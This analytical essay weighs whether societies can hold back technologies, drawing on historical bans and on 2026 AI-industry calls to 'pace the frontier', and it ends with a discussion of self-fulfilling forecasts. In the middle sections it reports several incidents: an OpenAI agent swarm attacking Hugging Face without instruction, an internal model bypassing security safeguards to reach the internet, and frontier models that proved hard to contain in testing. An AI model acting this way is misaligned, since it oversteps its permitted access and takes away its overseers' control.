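People could change the course of AI by deciding not to build a system, or to build it later. Barnett and colleagues, who think the future of AI is already written, doubt that such decisions can achieve much. They propose that efforts to prevent a technology's development will fail when it offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages. They think a ban can succeed if an alternative works about as well for about the same price. Americans could nearly stop building nuclear power stations, for example, because they still had coal, gas and hydroelectric dams.

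Barnett and colleagues allow that people may be able to delay an advantageous technology or regulate its use, so the rule is narrower than it first sounds. Governments can also try to stop a technology from spreading once somebody has it. Most of the failures Barnett and colleagues cite were attempts to control use or spread, so they are only indirect evidence about whether anyone can prevent a technology's development.

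### Presses, cotton machines and codes

Their earliest case is the printing press. They write that Catholic monarchs tried to limit it through licensing and censorship but failed to curb the growth of Protestantism. Few of those monarchs wanted to get rid of printing, which they used themselves. Francis I of France came closest when he banned all printing in January 1535, after Protestants put up posters attacking the Mass, but he backed down within weeks and settled for a short list of approved printers.

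Controlling what printers published was easier. In Spain and Italy, where the Inquisition supported the censors, Protestantism never became a large movement, though censorship was only one of the reasons. The Ottoman Empire went without printing in Turkish for much longer. The first press run by Muslims in Istanbul published its first book in 1729, nearly three centuries after Gutenberg, although Jewish printers had worked in the city since the 1490s. Historians disagree about whether the sultans had banned such printing or readers preferred manuscripts. Any disadvantage the delay caused the empire came slowly, so the case is a weak test of a rule about quick advantages.

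Britain's ban on exporting machinery is better evidence for the rule. Parliament outlawed the export of cotton-making machinery in 1774, decades earlier than Barnett and colleagues date it, and skilled workers were not free to emigrate either. Samuel Slater, who had served an apprenticeship in a Derbyshire mill, sailed to New York in 1789, and by the end of 1790 his machines were spinning cotton in Rhode Island. Parliament repealed the ban in 1843. But it had only tried to reserve the machines for British manufacturers, not to stop them from existing, and it failed because one man could carry the designs in his memory.

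Encryption was even harder to contain. The United States classed strong encryption as a munition, so nobody could export it without a licence. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon turned up abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years but never charged him, although Barnett and colleagues say the government prosecuted developers. In 1993 the government proposed the Clipper chip, which would have given it a spare key to encrypted telephone calls. Hardly anyone wanted one, and the plan had failed within about three years. Most of the export rules lasted until 2000.

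Encryption is the best case for the rule that people cannot hold back a technology that competition favours. Banks and online shops badly needed it, weaker codes were a poor substitute, one person could write the software, and copying it cost nothing. An inspector could not have found every copy. It is hard to say which of these facts mattered most, because they all favoured the people who wanted encryption.

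### Nuclear weapons

Barnett and colleagues consider nuclear weapons the true test, because they have no substitute. Nobody prevented their development, and several countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. But they spread to far fewer countries than well-informed people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy said he could imagine a world in the 1970s with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. More than sixty years later there are nine. About thirty countries have explored building the bomb, and most stopped. South Africa built six and then dismantled them. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000.

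Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that produce them are large, expensive and fairly easy to find. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, inspectors check that members aren't diverting these materials to weapons. The United States also promised to defend its allies and pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their programmes.

Barnett and colleagues could fairly reply that an ally's protection is a substitute for the bomb, so countries that gave up the bomb fit their rule. But American governments chose to offer that protection and could have withheld it. Barnett and colleagues would therefore be conceding that people can change which technologies the rule covers by creating substitutes.

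Solar power is a more ordinary example. In the mid-1970s, solar panels cost over $100 per watt of capacity, in roughly today's money, and could not compete with coal. Germany, Japan, China and other countries subsidised panels for decades, and by 2019 the price had fallen below 40 cents per watt. A country that wants to close its coal plants now has a cheap alternative. Nobody had to ban anything to bring this about, though the price would probably have fallen much less without competition among manufacturers.

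### Germs, genes and clones

In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme to build biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which banned them worldwide, took effect in 1975 but included no inspections. The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty and signed it, then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, but President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

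The Soviet breach is a strong argument against relying on an agreement that nobody can check. Some Soviet scientists justified their work by assuming that the Americans were cheating too. Yet the United States did not restart its programme, even when it suspected the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty. It had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, which made biological weapons easier to give up.

In one of the best-known cases, scientists themselves called a halt to research. In July 1974 a group of molecular biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to stop certain experiments that joined DNA from different species, because the experiments might create a dangerous microbe. As far as anyone knows, everybody complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the halt with rules that required stricter containment for riskier experiments. In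 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants, and it later relaxed them as the fears faded.

The halt lasted about seven months and was never meant to be permanent, so it doesn't contradict the rule about bans. But it shows that competitors can stop promising work for a while. The field was small, its members knew one another, and most depended on the same few funders. The rules also affected who first made human insulin in bacteria. A Harvard team that wanted to use the natural human gene had to take its work to a high-security laboratory in England. The new company Genentech built the gene from chemicals, a method the rules treated more leniently, and succeeded first, in 1978.

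Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning looks like a counterexample. Scottish scientists announced Dolly the sheep in 1997, and nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby since, though a Chinese team cloned monkeys in 2018. They answer that cloning would take decades to give a country any advantage, so one generation of restraint is weak evidence that people can hold back such a technology. That seems right, and parents who want a child also have other ways to have one.

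| Technology | Advantage | Substitutes | How easy to check | Who decided | How long restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing | Large but slow | Manuscripts | Hard | Monarchs and churches | Weeks for France's total ban; centuries for censorship |
| Cotton machinery | Large, within years | Slower handwork | Hard | Parliament | 69 years in law; about 16 before Slater copied it |
| Strong encryption | Large and quick | Weak encryption | Nearly impossible | US government | About 3 years for Clipper; until 2000 for most export rules |
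| Nuclear weapons | Overwhelming and quick | An ally's protection | Fairly easy | Governments, under superpower pressure | Spread limited since 1970 |
| Biological weapons | Disputed | Nuclear weapons | Very hard | Nixon, then treaty members | Since 1969 in the US; Soviet Union cheated |
| Joining DNA | Large, within years | Few | Fairly easy in funded laboratories | Scientists, then their funders | 7 months for the halt; a few years for strict rules |
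| Human cloning | Small or slow | Ordinary birth, fertility treatment | Hard | Scientists and many legislatures | About 30 years so far |
| Solar power (promoted, not restrained) | Small at first | Coal and gas | Easy | Governments | Decades of subsidy |

How easily compliance can be checked, which Barnett and colleagues' rule leaves out, seems to matter at least as much as advantage. Nuclear weapons offered the greatest advantage in the table, yet governments limited their spread better than that of encryption or cotton machinery. Eight cases, chosen because they are famous, can't prove a general law.

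### The technologies nobody remembers

In her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, listed technologies that people had held back although somebody stood to gain from them, including gene editing of human embryos, geoengineering, and some medical research. For about thirty years, American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year. Maas made a similar case the same year in *Paths Untaken*, an essay on the history of technological restraint. Both argued that restraint is more common than people in AI tend to assume.

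Abandoned technologies are easy to overlook because nobody sees what they would have done. Suppose 20 technologies would each have given an overwhelming advantage, and people held back five of them. The 15 that went ahead changed the world, so a historian counts them all. Of the five held back, perhaps only one left enough evidence for her to see its importance. She will count 16 overwhelming technologies, with one held back, and conclude that restraint works 6% of the time, when the true figure is 25%.

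Biological weapons may be an example of a technology that people held back even though competition favoured it. American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s suggested that aircraft could spread germs over a very large area, although people now often say that the great powers gave the weapons up because they were useless. If Nixon had continued the American programme, historians might now say that the great powers could not have resisted building these weapons.

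The opposite mistake is to count a failed technology as a case of restraint. The United States spent about $1 billion on a nuclear-powered bomber before Kennedy cancelled it in 1961. The reactor needed so much shielding that the aircraft would have performed badly, so he gave up very little. Lists like Grace's and Maas's may contain more such cases than they seem to, since it is hard to tell what a technology would have been worth.

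The best way to reduce both errors is to ask what informed people expected before anyone knew the outcome. AI is an excellent test by that standard, because the heads of the leading companies have said publicly that they expect it to be enormously powerful. It also resembles several earlier cases. Training a leading model takes large data centres and specialised chips, which are easier to detect than a microbe. But a thief can copy the finished model as a file, and a single researcher may be able to memorise a better algorithm, as Slater did with his designs.

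### What the companies asked for

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 people from Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). AI company employees, not their chief executives, were the first to use that name. They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case a slowdown became necessary, but they did not ask for a pause. They argued that no company or country could slow development alone (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

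Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). He was also alarmed by an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

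He proposed three steps:

- Each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access that its own employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some forms of coordination would raise legal problems and need the government's support.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to check that the other side complies.

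Amodei distinguished this from a pause. In 2023 thousands of people, including Musk, had signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and no leading company had stopped. Amodei thought a pause had made little sense then because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believed that even an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the danger.

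Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Dario Amodei's rivals endorsed him within nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing. In an interview released the same day, he reportedly said OpenAI had too much safety work to do to go public that year. Hassabis said the direction was correct, though the details needed work.

None of the four executives promised that day in 2026 to train a model more slowly. Anthropic committed to letting in evaluators, who could verify a slowdown if one happened. The executives started with the rules and kept working, whereas Berg's group had stopped their own experiments before discussing rules.

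### Why then, and for whose benefit?

In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a September interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin mentions several events that led up to these calls: the Hugging Face attack, an Anthropic report on users who had tried to get help with biological weapons, and a warning by Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Martin thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma. If each would gladly slow down once it was sure the others would too, they are instead in an assurance game, where restraint is easier to sustain. But a company could easily endorse an essay in either situation, so endorsements don't show which one the companies are in.

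Other explanations are less flattering to the companies. Congress was under pressure to act before the November elections, and Berkowitz suggests that companies may have wanted to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. In an analysis for the Chinese news site Huxiu, *阿尔特曼、马斯克，同时给AI踩刹车*, 黄 (2026) points out that outside evaluation and safety monitoring would add costs that only a few giants could afford. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

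Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous, but objected to letting him set the speed of development while his company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf thought nothing about AI's future was inevitable, because regulation changes what is profitable.

The danger can be real even if these suspicions are correct. A car maker that lobbies for compulsory brakes may hope to ruin a rival that can't make them, but brakes still prevent crashes. Sacks's dare was still a fair test, because a company that believes a slowdown is urgent should be willing to slow down somewhat without a law.

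### Nvidia, investors and the president

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, at first sounded sympathetic, saying in August that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control. By 19 September he had told CBS that the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 was zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). He wanted the United States to move as fast as it could, but not to release unsafe products, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*.

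The Korean reporter 정 (2026), in *"AI 속도 조절" vs "기술로 해결"*, describes a disagreement between Huang and Amodei, who spoke one after the other at a conference in San Francisco on 15 September. Amodei compared AI to a car with faulty brakes and said its maker should first look at its own practices. He also said people were using only 5% to 10% of the value of existing AI, so the market could keep growing during a slowdown. Huang called safety an engineering problem and said companies did not have to choose between safety and speed. He saw no need for new laws, because a company could decide not to release a product it hadn't shown to be safe.

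Huang's reply addresses products but not Amodei's main worry. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not for sale. A company can refuse to release a dangerous model and still lose control of it during testing, or use it to build a more dangerous one.

A slowdown might leave Nvidia's chips unsold, which is an obvious structural reason for Huang's position. That alone doesn't explain his change of tone, since Nvidia was selling the same chips in August. But a slowdown was hypothetical then, and by mid-September four of the companies' leaders supported a proposal for one.

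Investors' reactions were mixed. Shares in AI companies fell in the week after Amodei's essay, and Martin expected the market to discourage caution. Anthropic nevertheless raised $81 billion in November in the largest public offering on record. Its shares rose by 15.9% on 30 November, when it announced a delay in training its next model, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's price can move for many reasons. Investors may have admired the company's caution or decided that the delay was too short to hurt it.

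President Trump at first rejected the warnings. In a public phone call on 14 September, Huang agreed with him that the people predicting doom were perpetrating a hoax, and said that Trump "saw through all of that" (PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang tells Trump the president 'saw through' AI doomsaying*). At the White House later that month, Huang pressed Amodei in person about his warnings and led the effort to rename AI "super intelligence", according to Stan's *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White House* (2026).

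On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as a one-page agreement that Trump called "morally binding". It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility. Basu reads it as an agreement to press ahead and let companies police themselves. The accord gave Amodei part of his first step but set no limit on speed.

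Trump then softened his tone somewhat, saying "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave America far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026).

### China and the Shenzhen talks

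Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over authoritarian governments, because beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead. In November he put the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. That is shorter than the extra year or two he hoped to gain, so his plan for a slowdown needs either a longer lead or an agreement with China. He favours restricting chip exports, which would lengthen the lead. According to 黄, Altman emphasised shared safety rules with China more.

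In September, Berkowitz found no comparable moment of alarm in China. By November there was some evidence of one. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. This makes it harder to claim that Chinese leaders could never take the danger seriously, although an essay in a party journal is not a policy.

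Around Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the US and China agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) applauded in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, November 2026).

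Neither account mentions slowing AI development. A hotline could prevent a misunderstanding during an emergency and may help officials get used to working together, but it doesn't restrict anyone's AI training. The two governments would also have to agree on how to check each other. The Biological Weapons Convention is a warning here, and nuclear inspections are the better model, because large data centres are easier to detect than secret laboratories.

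### What the companies did

OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of its internal models bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Lotz (2026) adds in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that on 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should exceed human intelligence.

Some of the companies' staff doubted that this was enough. On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees of the two companies no longer believed that their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether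 to keep future models for internal use only. That would protect customers, but a company could still use such a model to build the next one, the process that worried Amodei in September.

Six days later Anthropic announced several changes. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, lists them:

- It put off pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January.
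- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better software for detecting misuse.
- It was moving more than 100 staff to safety and security work, including some of its most senior researchers on capabilities, after moving dozens earlier.
- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

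Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates how long these steps would delay AI progress. In the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The company's researchers keep working during the delay, so they can start in January with better methods than they had in November. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and AI that could do nearly all office work would come about four weeks later.

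Waiting to use a new model delays research by less than the length of the wait, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose each new model makes research 20% faster than the last one did. During a 14-day wait, researchers using the old model do work that would have taken about 11.7 days (14/1.2) with the new one, so they lose about 2.3 days. Over six generations of models, with a 14-day wait for each, they lose about two weeks in total.

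In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) was scathing about the 14-day wait. He had earlier compared the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. In September he thought Amodei was proposing to slow to about 50 km/h, but now he thought 85 was closer. Amodei described the wait as a small first step, and has asked for a law that would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. Lifland estimates that a wait of that length would delay full automation of AI research by about two months.

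### Who was able to slow down?

People who explain history by individual choices can point to how quickly the agenda changed. In August no leading company was publicly calling for slower progress. Then Anthropic's chief executive published an essay, and within a day the heads of three rivals had agreed with it. Seventeen days later six companies signed an accord that endorsed outside evaluators. Another leader of Anthropic might have kept quiet. Huang, who ran a different company with different interests, tried to move events in the opposite direction.

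But Amodei was probably not essential to the timing. The staff statement had appeared in July, Coxon had already alarmed the public, and members of Congress wanted to act. If Amodei had published nothing, Altman or Hassabis might well have said something similar within a few months, though it is less certain what they would have asked for. Amodei's plan started with evaluators inside the companies, and the White House accord took up a version of that idea.

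The participants' own statements support the structural explanation. Nearly everyone who called for a slowdown said that a company could not slow down alone, and Amodei said the same of the democratic countries. He still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". On this view, the leaders could say what they liked, but competition left them able to do very little about it.

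OpenAI and Anthropic later each delayed some training without any agreement that the other would do the same, which complicates that claim. So "we can't slow down alone" must mean something weaker, for example that a company can't do it for long or without losing ground. How long a company can slow down depends on the size of its lead and on what its investors and staff will tolerate. Anthropic's shares rose after its announcement, which suggests that it had not yet reached the limit.

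Amodei also thinks that competition can spread restraint, because a careful company can lead others to follow its example in what he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic has to stay near the front for this to work well, which drives the others to race towards superintelligence too. Both effects are plausible, but recruits are more likely to spread a practice that places little burden on a company, such as admitting evaluators, than to persuade a rival to give up its place in the race.

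### What would count as restraint

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained in November that nobody knew what pacing meant or how to carry it out. Without a definition, a company can describe almost any decision as restraint, including one it would have made anyway. Delaying a model to fix a security hole may be good business, and holding back one that criminals could misuse protects the company from lawsuits.

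The most direct evidence of restraint would be slower progress inside the companies. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, the company now does in six months what used to take a year. Returning to the old rate would add six months each time, far more than any delay Anthropic has announced. If METR repeated its assessment and found that progress had slowed while the company's computing budget was still growing, the slowdown would be hard to dismiss as public relations.

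Outsiders could also judge whether a company is holding back by how it uses its computing power. A company that cuts the share of its chips it uses for improving capabilities, and lets evaluators confirm the figure, has given up something its rivals want. Moving 100 people to safety work is weaker evidence of restraint if AI agents can take over their old work. Postponing a product launch is weaker still, because the company may already be using the unreleased model to design the next one.

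A company that holds back also has to keep doing so when a rival refuses to join in. Hassabis had endorsed Amodei's essay in September, but the day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind credited a leap in its Gemini models to AI improving itself, as Constantin notes. Anthropic has said that it will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. If it did so while a competitor overtook it, and its board and shareholders accepted the loss, that would be much better evidence that people can hold back AI than anything the chief executives said in September.

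## Does calling AI inevitable help to make it so?

If AI companies hear often enough that none of them can slow down alone, they may stop trying, which would make the claim truer. Calling an AI outcome inevitable goes further, since it means the outcome will occur whatever anyone now decides. People who believe this may act differently, whether or not it was true when first claimed. Investors put in money, and engineers go where the money is. Rivals hurry to avoid falling behind, and opponents save their energy for fights they think they can win.

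In 1948 Robert Merton, the sociologist who studied multiple discovery, named this effect the self-fulfilling prophecy. His best-known example was a sound bank that fails because of a rumour that it is about to fail. A bank run is an extreme case, since fear alone can cause it. Confidence in a new technology brings in money for engineers and factories, but the prediction comes true only if the technology works.

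Suppose a technology has a 20% chance of arriving within ten years if investors think it is hopeless, and an 80% chance if they are certain of it. If they put the chance at *p*, the true chance is 0.2 + 0.6*p*, so their estimate is correct only at 50%. If a forecaster convinces them that the chance is 90%, the true chance rises to 74%. The forecast has made the technology much more likely to arrive, but it is still too optimistic. If investors notice this and lower their estimate to 74%, the true chance falls to about 64%, and further corrections take it back towards 50%. A forecast like this has a lasting effect only if investors fail to notice that it is too high, or if the money they have already spent produces results that justify their confidence.

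### Moore's law

The chip industry is the best-known case of companies planning around a forecast. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for at least ten years. In 1975 he changed this to every two years. According to Intel's *Moore's Law*, the observation became a target for the company and its competitors. Van Gerven's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* quotes Moore as saying that it "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress".

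A shared target is useful because a company making a new generation of chips needs new materials and etching machines from other firms. Suppliers have no customers if they are ready two years early, and they hold everybody up if they are two years late. The historian Christophe Lécuyer argues in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) that Moore and his associates promoted the law for this reason, and also to sell chips and beat competitors. They set up national and later international roadmaps for the industry. Hundreds of scientists and engineers from companies, universities and government worked on the American one, according to the National Research Council's *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004).

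But the law looks more accurate than it was, because people kept revising it. Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, traces several versions, which imply very different rates of growth:

| Version | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's 1965 forecast | 1 year | 1,024-fold |
| Popular version | 18 months | About 100-fold |
| Moore's 1975 forecast | 2 years | 32-fold |
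| Memory chips, late 1970s to mid-1990s | 26 months | About 25-fold |

The versions don't all measure the same thing either. The popular one describes a chip's performance, while the figure for memory chips measures how densely manufacturers packed the transistors. An industry could claim to have obeyed Moore's law whether its chips improved 30-fold or 1,000-fold in a decade.

### A target or a trend?

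One way to tell whether a target sets the pace of progress is to check whether the progress began before the target. Moore based his 1965 forecast on several years of past data, so chips were already improving quickly before anyone could plan around it. He later told Mollick that he didn't think anybody was planning their business around the 1975 version. He said this thirty years afterwards, and it fits awkwardly with Lécuyer's picture of him as a deliberate promoter, but on either account the trend began before companies could plan around it.

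A company could lose money by falling behind Moore's law whether or not it believed in the law. Around 1980, American firms designing the next memory chip tried to get ahead by using techniques meant for the generation after it, and ran into delays. In earlier years the whole industry would have waited for them. But Japanese firms, which had caught up with the help of a government research programme, improved their existing design and reached the market almost two years sooner. By 1983 they had three-quarters of the world market for this type of chip.

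A third kind of evidence is that commitment to Moore's law did not prevent delays when the engineering got harder. Intel was more committed to the law than anyone, yet it struggled for years in the late 2010s to mass-produce its next generation of chips. The target probably helped suppliers coordinate and made progress steadier. Competition and falling costs would probably have produced much of the same improvement without it, but nobody can say how much more slowly, because there was no chip industry without the target to compare against.

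### From confidence to computing power

AI companies expect larger models to be better, which helps them raise money. They spend the money on chips, train a larger model and find that it is better, which helps them raise more. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said that companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in computing, so "some amount of future progress is already locked in". That is fair for existing data centres, because their owners would lose money by leaving them idle. It is less true of money that investors have only promised, because they can change their minds.

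Pessimistic predictions can also be self-fulfilling. In 2018, Musk thought nobody would pay for OpenAI's computing. If Microsoft had agreed, he might well have been right.

Confidence can lead companies to buy more chips and can attract researchers who improve the algorithms, but it can't change how much capability the extra computing adds. If extra computing had added almost no capability, companies would have spent billions and improved AI very little.

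In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025), O'Sullivan takes a darker view of the same loop, which he calls "the manufacture of inevitability". In his account, investors put in money because human-level AI seems near, researchers join the companies where the future seems to be happening, and governments put off regulation to avoid handicapping their own industries. Other kinds of AI lose staff and money, leaving fewer alternatives to the predicted future. He adds that since the middle of the last century, people have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades, which is soon enough to justify huge investments but far enough away to postpone any reckoning.

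O'Sullivan's point about other kinds of AI matters most, because it means a forecast could change which systems people build as well as how soon. It might discourage work on Drago's tools for assisting workers, for example. His point about the receding date is weaker now, since the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts closer during 2026. He also gives too little weight to results. Microsoft's reported $10 billion investment in OpenAI came two months after the release of ChatGPT, and watching people use it must have persuaded investors more than hearing repeatedly that AI was inevitable.

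Funders may still favour people who sound certain. In *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, danah boyd (2024) observes that venture capitalists want to hear in a pitch that a technology will have a definite effect, and so does the National Science Foundation, which funds much American research. Critics have a similar incentive, because confident pessimism appeals to their own funders and makes for good opinion pieces. If so, the public hears more certainty from both sides than most researchers feel. But boyd also sees some value in such projections. NASA scientists, for example, find it easier to work together through years of uncertain funding when they treat a distant mission as a settled plan.

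### Missile gaps

A forecast about a rival can be self-fulfilling even if it is wrong about the rival. In the late 1950s American officials expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on closing the "missile gap". By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped American intelligence to cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which meant that the United States was ahead. It nevertheless deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union had roughly caught up by about 1970.

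The false belief clearly helped the people who wanted more missiles. It is harder to show that the belief caused the race, since Kennedy's government kept building missiles after learning that the belief was false. The air force, its supporters in Congress and fear of what the Soviets might do next could have produced much the same build-up without it.

In a 2018 paper, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that describing AI development as a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and could make conflict more likely. Governments have often described it this way. According to *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025), Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. A 2025 American executive order called on the country to act decisively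 to keep its lead.

Whether calling AI inevitable matters depends on the game the competitors are in. In a prisoner's dilemma it changes nothing, because each side does better by racing whatever the other does. But in an assurance game, where each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same, a frightening speech can start the race by making a leader doubt her rival's restraint. By Mallaby's account, a false rumour about Anthropic hurried OpenAI into releasing ChatGPT, much as false fears of a missile gap fed the arms race on a larger scale.

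O'Sullivan argues that talk of an arms race with China rules out cooperation or restraint. That seems too strong, since Trump and Xi discussed AI in 2026 after years of such talk. But they announced no limits on AI development, and officials who expect the other side to cheat will find limits hard to defend at home.

### "Technology" as an actor

The American historian Leo Marx thought that the word "technology" was itself part of the problem. In a 2010 essay he wrote that "technology, as such, makes nothing happen", and warned that people who treat it as an actor relieve themselves of difficult decisions and come to feel politically powerless. Schneider quotes the passage in *Technology as "an all-purpose agent of change"* and recommends avoiding the word wherever possible. The sentence "AI will eliminate office jobs" has a similar problem, because it names nobody a voter could argue with.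 Rewriting it as "Employers will replace office staff with AI if it is cheaper" raises questions about taxes and employment law.

Naming the employer can also mislead, if keeping her staff while her rivals replaced theirs would bankrupt her. Leo Marx's sentence also fits a steam engine better than it fits the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026. Nobody asked those agents to attack, although people had built them and set them to work.

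His warning about powerlessness is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) criticises the American senator Bernie Sanders for describing AI as an outside force acting on society. Yet Sanders also proposes a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay and much higher taxes on the rich. He talks about the technology like a determinist, but he plainly believes that voters can decide how it affects them.

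### Three manifestos

Oldenburg and Papyshev looked for determinism in one text from each of three camps. They chose *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to represent people worried about extinction. MIRI wants governments to be able to halt the development of superintelligence. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, represents those who want faster progress. The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents critics of AI's present harms. DAIR wants the communities affected by AI to have a say in research and to be free to refuse harmful systems.

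Oldenburg and Papyshev found determinism in all three. They argue that each presents the future as fixed except for one way to change it, the remedy its writer favours. Andreessen rejects determinism in theory but treats markets and technology as the only way to prosperity. DAIR also rejects it but expects AI to entrench existing inequalities unless people organise against this from below. MIRI expects extinction unless governments act together soon.

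A doctor who tells a patient that an infection will kill him unless he takes antibiotics isn't a fatalist. MIRI and DAIR also make conditional forecasts, and Andreessen would hardly bother to attack regulators if he thought they couldn't get in the way. None of the three claims inevitability in the strict sense. Oldenburg and Papyshev found that each camp recognises very few ways of changing course, which is a fair criticism, though one text is a small sample of any camp. They also leave open how such ideas reach policymakers, so their study can't show that the manifestos changed any policy.

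### Warnings and interests

People often describe a default outcome because they want to prevent it. "Pacing the Frontier", a statement from AI company employees that Clark reprinted, warned of a "real risk" that AI would advance too fast for people to understand or control. If governments provide the tools the employees asked for, the warning will have made that outcome less likely.

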